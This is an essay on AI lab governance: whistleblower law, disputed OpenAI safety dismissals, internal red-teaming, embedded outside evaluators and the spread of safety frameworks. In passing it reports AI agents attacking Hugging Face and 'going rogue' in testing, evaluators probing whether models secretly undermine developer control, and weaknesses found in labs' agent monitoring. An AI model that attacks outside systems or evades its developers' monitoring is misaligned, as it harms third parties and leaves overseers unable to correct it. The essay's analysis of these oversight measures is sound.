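For several years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an unusually strong agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked by refusing at nearly $2 million.

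The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises.

Sorting made these agreements matter more. If worried people leave a lab, its former employees become some of its best-informed critics. They no longer have a job there to lose, but OpenAI's terms gave them something else to lose. The terms also hid the problem, because the people who signed couldn't explain their silence.

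In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

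- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk, and no financial punishment for such criticism
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

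Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI, and none of those still working there gave their names. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That is fair, since the letter asked for the means to blow the whistle and disclosed very little. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness, because the signers said they couldn't safely make a detailed accusation.

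Contracts were only part of the problem. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI had become a harder place to publish research on the risks of very powerful AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was suitable to publish. A researcher who can't publish an awkward result has one less way to warn people without becoming a whistleblower.

### What the labs promise

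That summer US senators wrote to OpenAI about its exit terms. In the letter, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked the company to describe its rules against retaliation, its reporting channels and who received the reports. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

Other labs were slower or less specific. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had promised in its safety framework to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it, and had ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. xAI wrote in its 2025 risk framework that staff were protected if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that include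 ways to report misconduct, but the codes range from bribery to harassment and contain little about dangerous models.

A published policy at least lets employees hold the company to what it wrote. To show whether the system works, a lab would also have to publish how many reports it received, how many went to somebody outside the reporter's chain of command, and what happened to the people who made them. OpenAI had the most complete public policy of any lab, yet two years later its executives reportedly dismissed warnings about testing.

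### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law specifically to protect whistleblowers at frontier labs. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

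SB 53's protection for reporting broken rules is probably more useful than its protection for reporting dangers. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that the lab skipped a promised test without having to prove that anyone would have died. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

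*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people who qualify as whistleblowers and weakened the safeguards. Sorting makes the final definition less useful, because it covers safety staff, who are the most likely to leave a lab they think is careless, and leaves out most of the capabilities staff who remain. An engineer like Coxon, who trained models, would probably not qualify. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but that law offers little help to someone who reports a danger that is legal.

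In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The Directive covers breaches of law, not dangers as such, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach. People can report within the company or to the authorities, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous online reporting tool. They can also go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if an earlier report produced no suitable action in time. It is doubtful how much of this would help someone who works in San Francisco. British law, which covers DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a danger to health or safety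 even when nobody has broken a law.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report violations of law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, explains that employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court. A court could order the company to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, and employees could not waive these rights in an employment contract.

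| | California's SB 53 | EU Directive, for the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 | No |
| Who | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Anyone who learned of a breach through work | Employees of AI companies |
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of law, or a substantial danger |
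| To whom | State or federal authorities, or inside the company | Authorities, inside the company, sometimes the public | Federal authorities, or inside the company |

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill to SB 53 because its danger test doesn't require a catastrophe. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. It is unclear whether that employee would have had any protection, because nobody died and the damage may not have come near $1 billion. Under the federal bill, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific" danger would have been enough.

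congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, showed no progress on the bill itself in spring 2026, almost a year after its introduction. In June Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for that month shows senators' amendments to the defence bill "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received them but not voted on them. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the House with one from a Senate committee, so the full Senate had apparently not acted by then.

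### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects people who share information with a private safety organisation. This became important at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing", which the *Pacing the Frontier* letter made famous.

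According to early reports, OpenAI suspected the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A lab has good reason to guard such information, since it could help somebody break in.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press. It told reporters the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said what any of them did.

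The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the group's joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three also deny leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

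Wang's explanation fits the company's claim that the violations went beyond METR, but a company looking for pretexts would also find a different one for each person. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence. Both could be true, since someone may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less inconvenient employee.

The three don't fit the definition of a whistleblower well on either account. By OpenAI's account they mishandled secrets, and by their own, Korbak and Balesni were doing their jobs when they spoke to outsiders. Before the three had given their side, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told his followers that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect those, although that didn't settle whether OpenAI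 had acted well. American law still gives staff the least protection when they go to an independent organisation, which the "Right to Warn" signers wanted as a channel in 2024.

OpenAI has dismissed at least two people who had raised safety or security concerns, officially for other reasons. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had written a memo criticising its security. By his account, which thezvi examines in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of just warning him. The official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers months earlier. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

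A large company will sometimes dismiss a critic for a good reason, so three disputed cases don't prove retaliation. But employees deciding whether to speak up have to judge by what they can see, and each time they have seen a critic leave and the company give a reason they couldn't check.

### What the remaining staff may learn

Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The joint letter says that the company's messages about the case had left current employees "afraid to speak". OpenAI rejects this. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed with the three about the value of outside evaluators.

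The fear caused by the dismissals could matter more than the loss of three people. In the earlier example, 20 informed employees each have a 5% chance of reporting. If the lab replaces three of them with people who each have a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to 59%. If the dismissals also frighten the other 17 enough to lower their chances to 3% each, it falls to 41%. This would happen even if OpenAI's account were true, as long as the staff didn't believe it.

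Some employees may instead take their concerns to the state attorney general, because the law protects them better there than when they talk to METR. That would suit California, which complains that OpenAI tells it too little. But a state lawyer may need weeks to understand a test result that an evaluator could understand in an afternoon. Reporting to the state is also a much bigger step than talking to a researcher the company has invited in, so employees would probably not report small worries until they had grown.

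OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing any secrets or reopening the three cases. It could give staff written rules on what they may share with outside evaluators, name someone who can answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and promise not to fire anyone for following that person's advice. Labs will need such rules anyway if they let in embedded assessors, who can't do their work unless employees feel safe talking to them.

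## Internal red-teaming and the move to outside evaluators

If a lab finds its own problems and acts on them, nobody has to blow the whistle. In internal red-teaming, a lab's own staff look for failures in its models, safeguards or plans. In a safety review, people then decide whether the results are bad enough to change or delay a release. A lab that loses the staff who worry about risk may do both jobs worse, though it can pay outside evaluators to make up for some of the loss.

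### What testers need

Testers need the skill to think of ways a system could fail, access to the system early enough for their findings to matter, and time to test it before the launch. They also have to be willing to report a result that could delay the work of hundreds of colleagues.

Labs that pay this well can usually hire skilled people, and a new tester can have their predecessor's access from the first day. Managers decide how much time testers get, although worried staff are probably the ones who ask for more.

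As with whistleblowing, sorting mainly threatens the willingness to report problems. Suppose a model does something odd in a test on the Thursday before a Monday launch. A tester who thinks catastrophe is plausible may spend the weekend finding out why, while one who thinks the idea is silly may, in good faith, log it as a bug and not investigate further. A lab would struggle to restore this willingness through hiring, because interviews reveal little about what an applicant will do with an inconvenient result.

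Whether a lab finds flaws in its own systems seems to depend less on how worried its staff are about AI risk. The evaluator METR sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* reports that the employee found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Anthropic's staff are probably more worried than OpenAI's, but a visitor still found problems that Anthropic had missed.

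A lab whose staff worry about risk can also review its own work badly. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its models were used, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model.

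### Safety teams at the labs

Even an exact count of a lab's safety staff would be hard to interpret, because so much alignment work also makes models more useful. The public learns about these teams largely from news that they have been disbanded or that members have left.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It had set up Mission Alignment, a small team, in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making very powerful AI benefit everyone. After disbanding it, OpenAI made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist and moved the other members to different teams.

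Losing the Mission Alignment team probably did little to reduce OpenAI's ability to test its models, since it wasn't a red team. The loss may have mattered more for dissent, because colleagues whose job is to talk about the company's mission could be useful to an employee who thinks the company is drifting from it.

At least five people in safety roles left OpenAI between January and early October 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January and three researchers in October, and David Robinson also left during this period. Five departures would be a quarter of a team of 20 but 1% of a team of 500, so the count alone doesn't give a turnover rate.

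Anthropic lost some of its best-known safety staff, first Sharma from safeguards research and later Joe Benton from the safety team. But Zarkesh says it also moved many capabilities researchers to safety work, so its safety staff may have grown overall.

Testers' authority matters as much as their numbers. At Google DeepMind, Shah's team can recommend against a launch but can't stop one. Constantin reports that in early October OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its own safety tests, which is the best recent evidence that testing can stop a launch there. But the public was watching OpenAI closely after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to know whether a failed test would have had the same effect with less public attention.

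A lab could show how much authority its safety staff have by publishing how often they recommended a delay and how often executives agreed. It would have to include the cases where executives overruled them, or the figures would make the company look better than it is.

### David Robinson and the nuclear comparison

Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week the company shelved Astra. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called OpenAI's culture broken. Constantin quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson thinks this approach no longer works now that AI is more capable, and cites OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing.

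Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. If he is right, hiring more people who worry about risk wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because they would face the same deadlines.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures add some of the layers Robinson asked for, but only the last might address his complaint about pace, and outsiders can't easily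 check it.

Extra reviews help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a review misses a serious fault 10% of the time. Two reviews that fail independently would both miss it only 1% of the time. But if 5% of launches are so rushed that neither review works, the fault gets through about 6% of the time. Adding a third review under the same deadline would lower this only to about 5%.

When a company's staff share the same views on risk, a second reviewer will probably dismiss the same odd results as the first because the danger seems far-fetched to both. The company could reduce this problem by keeping people who disagree or by bringing in outside reviewers.

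### Leaving to check the labs from outside

Researchers who want to do such reviews can work for an outside evaluator, an option that a simple division into cautious and careless labs leaves out. Benton chose this option and left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He published it early because of Coxon's resignation.

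Benton fears that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems much smarter than people. He thinks competition makes every frontier lab invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. His complaint applies to all frontier labs, so moving to another one wouldn't have helped.

He would count merely holding AI progress at its present pace as a success. He thinks the technical tools for this are achievable, but that companies lack the political will and the legal cover, since agreeing together to restrain themselves could break competition law. He doubts the political will can appear while nobody outside the labs can see what they are doing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. By joining METR, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

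Hubinger used to manage Benton, who takes Hubinger's estimate of the danger seriously. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, Coxon left the industry, and Benton went to an evaluator, although all three saw a large risk.

Josh Engels made a similar move from Google DeepMind in 2026, and METR now lists both men among its technical staff. Engels left a different employer, so his reasons may differ from Benton's. The two moves show that an evaluator can attract staff from a lab with a strong reputation for caution as well as from one inside a very large company.

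When a worried researcher leaves a lab, a survey of its staff will show a smaller share of worried people, whether the researcher joins an outside evaluator such as METR or leaves AI altogether. But a researcher at METR may still see unreleased models, and can study several labs instead of one.

### Bringing assessors inside

An embedded assessor works inside a lab for an outside body, with access close to an employee's. This arrangement goes further than the usual outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release.

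Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks tests shortly before release come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An AI system can do harm inside a company before its release, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't test by questioning a finished model.

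Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators closer access in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, according to Boero's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

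This gave METR stronger rights than before. Anthropic could still block publication of a review released that same month, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it didn't do so or redact anything. That review relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, so it contained fewer secrets to remove.

Deeper access gave METR more evidence that could be redacted. In November it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the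 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good if publishing secrets about faster AI research would speed up the race. But the redactions also mean readers have to take METR's word on the subject they most need to understand. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it's more of a pity that other researchers can't examine it.

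OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their main tasks:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and asks whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
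- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI may still want to buy Goodfire, which is awkward for a company assessing OpenAI's work.

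The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI allow the closest comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with "employee-like" access | Six people, with selected models, records and staff | Approved staff, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
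| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because it looks bad | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Telling readers about redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The arrangements at OpenAI will end on schedule unless the company agrees to continue. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. If they disagree, Transluce can complain to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report, so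 it can check whether executives are hiding bad news by calling it a trade secret.

Anthropic's arrangement has no such fixed end. But SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisors home if it dislikes their findings. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new access. Publication rights answer part of the complaint, since METR could tell the public if Anthropic threw it out, but they don't force Anthropic to let METR back in.

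### Whom the assessors can talk to

Both labs promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders are missing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

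Employees need OpenAI's approval to speak freely to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

One advantage of clear rules is that they can give employees written permission to talk to an assessor. Employees may well want that, since Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. But someone who knows something awkward may not be on the approved list. The rules require the assessor to tell the company if that person contacts them, so a nervous employee will probably keep quiet.

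Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from published rumours, but they also mean that an employee's account of a skipped test might reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something.

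### Whether assessors can replace internal critics

An outside assessor can replace part of what a lab loses when its worried testers leave. Suppose a lab's original red team finds a serious flaw 60% of the time and reports it in 90% of those cases, so the flaw reaches decision-makers 54% of the time. The team then leaves, and equally skilled replacements report only half of what they find, which lowers the figure to 30%. The lab then adds outside assessors, who see less but report everything they find.

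| Who is looking | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that somebody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff | 60% | 54% |
| Unworried replacements | 60% | 30% |
| Replacements, plus assessors with good access | 60% and 30% | 51% |
| Replacements, plus assessors with narrow access | 60% and 15% | About 40% |

The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that the two groups find flaws independently. With good access, the assessors nearly make up for the loss. Even if they found only flaws that the staff had also found, the third row would still come to 45%, because the assessors would report flaws that the staff might not. With narrow access they help much less. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about development.

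Assessors also need the independence to report everything, and Gyges doubts that METR has it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also traces some of METR's past funding to a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

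METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges points out that this use is worth a lot of money. But it is hard to test a company's models without using them, so I worry less about the free access than an auditor would about the social ties.

METR's record is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. It said plainly that Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and it disclosed the November redactions. But METR agreed with the conclusion itself, so that review doesn't show what would happen if METR decided that Anthropic should stop a training run. Anthropic might then restrict METR's access, and OpenAI would see how METR treats companies that give it access.

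Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an assessor, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture can recruit well beyond the small circle of people who worry about AI risk, which avoids some of METR's social ties, but it depends on Anthropic for payment. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

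METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months but has few staff. It lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, so an assessment team of six is equivalent to more than a fifth of them. Anthropic had more than 5,500 people on LinkedIn in the summer, or over 900 for each member of that team.

To grow, METR would have to recruit more people who understand frontier models and care about the danger, and many of them already work on safety at the labs. When METR hires one of them, the public gains an independent observer and a lab loses an internal critic. Whether that is a good trade depends on the lab. Anthropic has many other worried employees, so it can probably spare Benton more easily than a lab with only a handful could spare one.

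Outside assessors also can't do everything internal critics do. Employees can object to a plan when it is first suggested in a meeting, refuse to work on it, or threaten to resign together. Assessors mostly get involved once there is something to assess, and the lab doesn't need their labour to build the next model.

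## How safety norms spread between labs, or fail to

Anthropic began hosting embedded assessors in October 2026, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have had little choice after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If accidents explain most changes of this kind, where cautious researchers work matters less.

### Four ways sorting could change norms

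DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike: political pressure pushes them all the same way, organisations that are unsure what to do copy one another, and their staff belong to the same professions. *Institutional Isomorphism*, a guide to the paper from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains the third reason: people with the same education and professional networks share an idea of the best way to work, and organisations follow it. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell's paper led other researchers to study how hiring and the movement of staff change an industry.

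At AI labs, sorting could change safety norms in at least four ways.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying: people take practices with them when they change labs | A practice appears at a lab soon after people who used it elsewhere arrive | Labs adopt the practice before anyone moves |
| Race to the top: labs copy safety practices to compete for recruits | Labs copy what candidates ask about, especially if it is cheap and visible | Labs copy only after a law, a deadline or an accident |
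| Drift: each lab hires people who already share its views | Labs' policies and leaders' statements grow further apart | They grow more alike |
| Lowering: the cautious lab relaxes its standards to keep up | The most expensive promises go first, and the lab blames competition | The lab keeps promises that its rivals don't match |

Engineers have moved mostly from OpenAI to Anthropic, so OpenAI's habits should reach Anthropic much more easily than Anthropic's reach OpenAI. When worried people leave a careless lab, they take their good habits with them. New hires can bring better habits to that lab only if they move in the unpopular direction, as Dylan Scandinaro did when he left Anthropic for OpenAI.

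A race to the top also works badly if sorting has gone too far, because it depends on the careless lab still wanting to hire people who care about safety. Suppose 40 candidates have offers from both a cautious lab and a careless one, and ten choose the cautious lab because of a practice the careless lab lacks. If each of the ten would have been worth $5 million to the careless lab, it could justify spending up to $50 million on the practice. But if most worried candidates no longer apply there, and the practice changes the decision of only two people, adopting it is worth only $10 million. If the practice costs $20 million, the careless lab would adopt it in the first case but not in the second.

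### Where safety frameworks came from

Safety frameworks are the best test of these ideas, because every frontier lab now has one and the dates are public. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft.

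| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI publishes a draft |
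| August 2025 | xAI publishes a finished version |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |

In its post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) takes some of the credit for the spread of such policies. It writes that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar ones, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. OpenAI plausibly imitated Anthropic, since it adopted the same basic plan of testing for dangerous abilities and tying safeguards to the results.

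Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI said then that it was working on one. Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, came out six weeks before the summit, so political pressure may have influenced it too.

Pressure from governments explains the later dates much better than anything else. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. The companies that signed there, including all five frontier labs, had until the next summit, in Paris, to publish theirs. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released its draft as the summit opened. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress just before the summit, describing a safety advisory group and a board committee that could delay a release. If competition for recruits had been the main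 cause, the frameworks would probably not have appeared so close to the summits.

Staff moves explain very little of the sequence. Jan Leike and John Schulman, the best-known movers of 2024, both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, so they can't have brought Anthropic's policy to OpenAI. OpenAI had adopted its framework long before Scandinaro arrived.

Professional networks may still have mattered. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic with its first policy and encouraged other labs to write their own. METR grew out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Someone who leaves a lab to work outside the industry can therefore spread a norm to several labs, and a count of moves between labs would not show this.

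The labs' frameworks are less alike in content than in name. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control over AI. xAI's covered loss of control, but one of its standards for releasing a model was a lying rate below half on a particular honesty test. Staff at these two labs have shown the fewest outward signs of worry, which is consistent with drift. But xAI was also a very young company, and both labs may have cared less from the start about the risks they left out.

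Definitions of a disaster differ too. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the threshold in California's SB 53, so a lab can follow its own framework carefully and still leave out events that the state considers catastrophic.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is probably the best result Anthropic can claim for its first policy. A lab that doesn't compete for recruits worried about risk can ignore their wishes more easily than it can ignore a law.

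### The promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also requires a public plan for reducing risks, with goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and a risk report every three to six months.

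*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The company dropped its most burdensome promise, mostly kept the less burdensome ones, and named competition as a reason, which is almost exactly what lowering predicts.

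Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with its rivals. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is clearly low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could give a better answer, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models may also be impossible for one company to provide. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A lab with no competitors would have had the same problems, though it could have waited for the trial results.

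I see the revision as only partly a retreat, since Anthropic also made its risk reports more systematic and agreed to outside review in some circumstances. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hardest, and Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the levels where it expected pausing to be hardest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. He also says the change invites other labs to ask why they should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

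Anthropic has also begun revising the policy more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before the February 2026 revision, then five between February and July. Frequent changes may be sensible when the technology is moving this fast, but they make it harder for rivals to copy the standard and for staff to hold the company to it.

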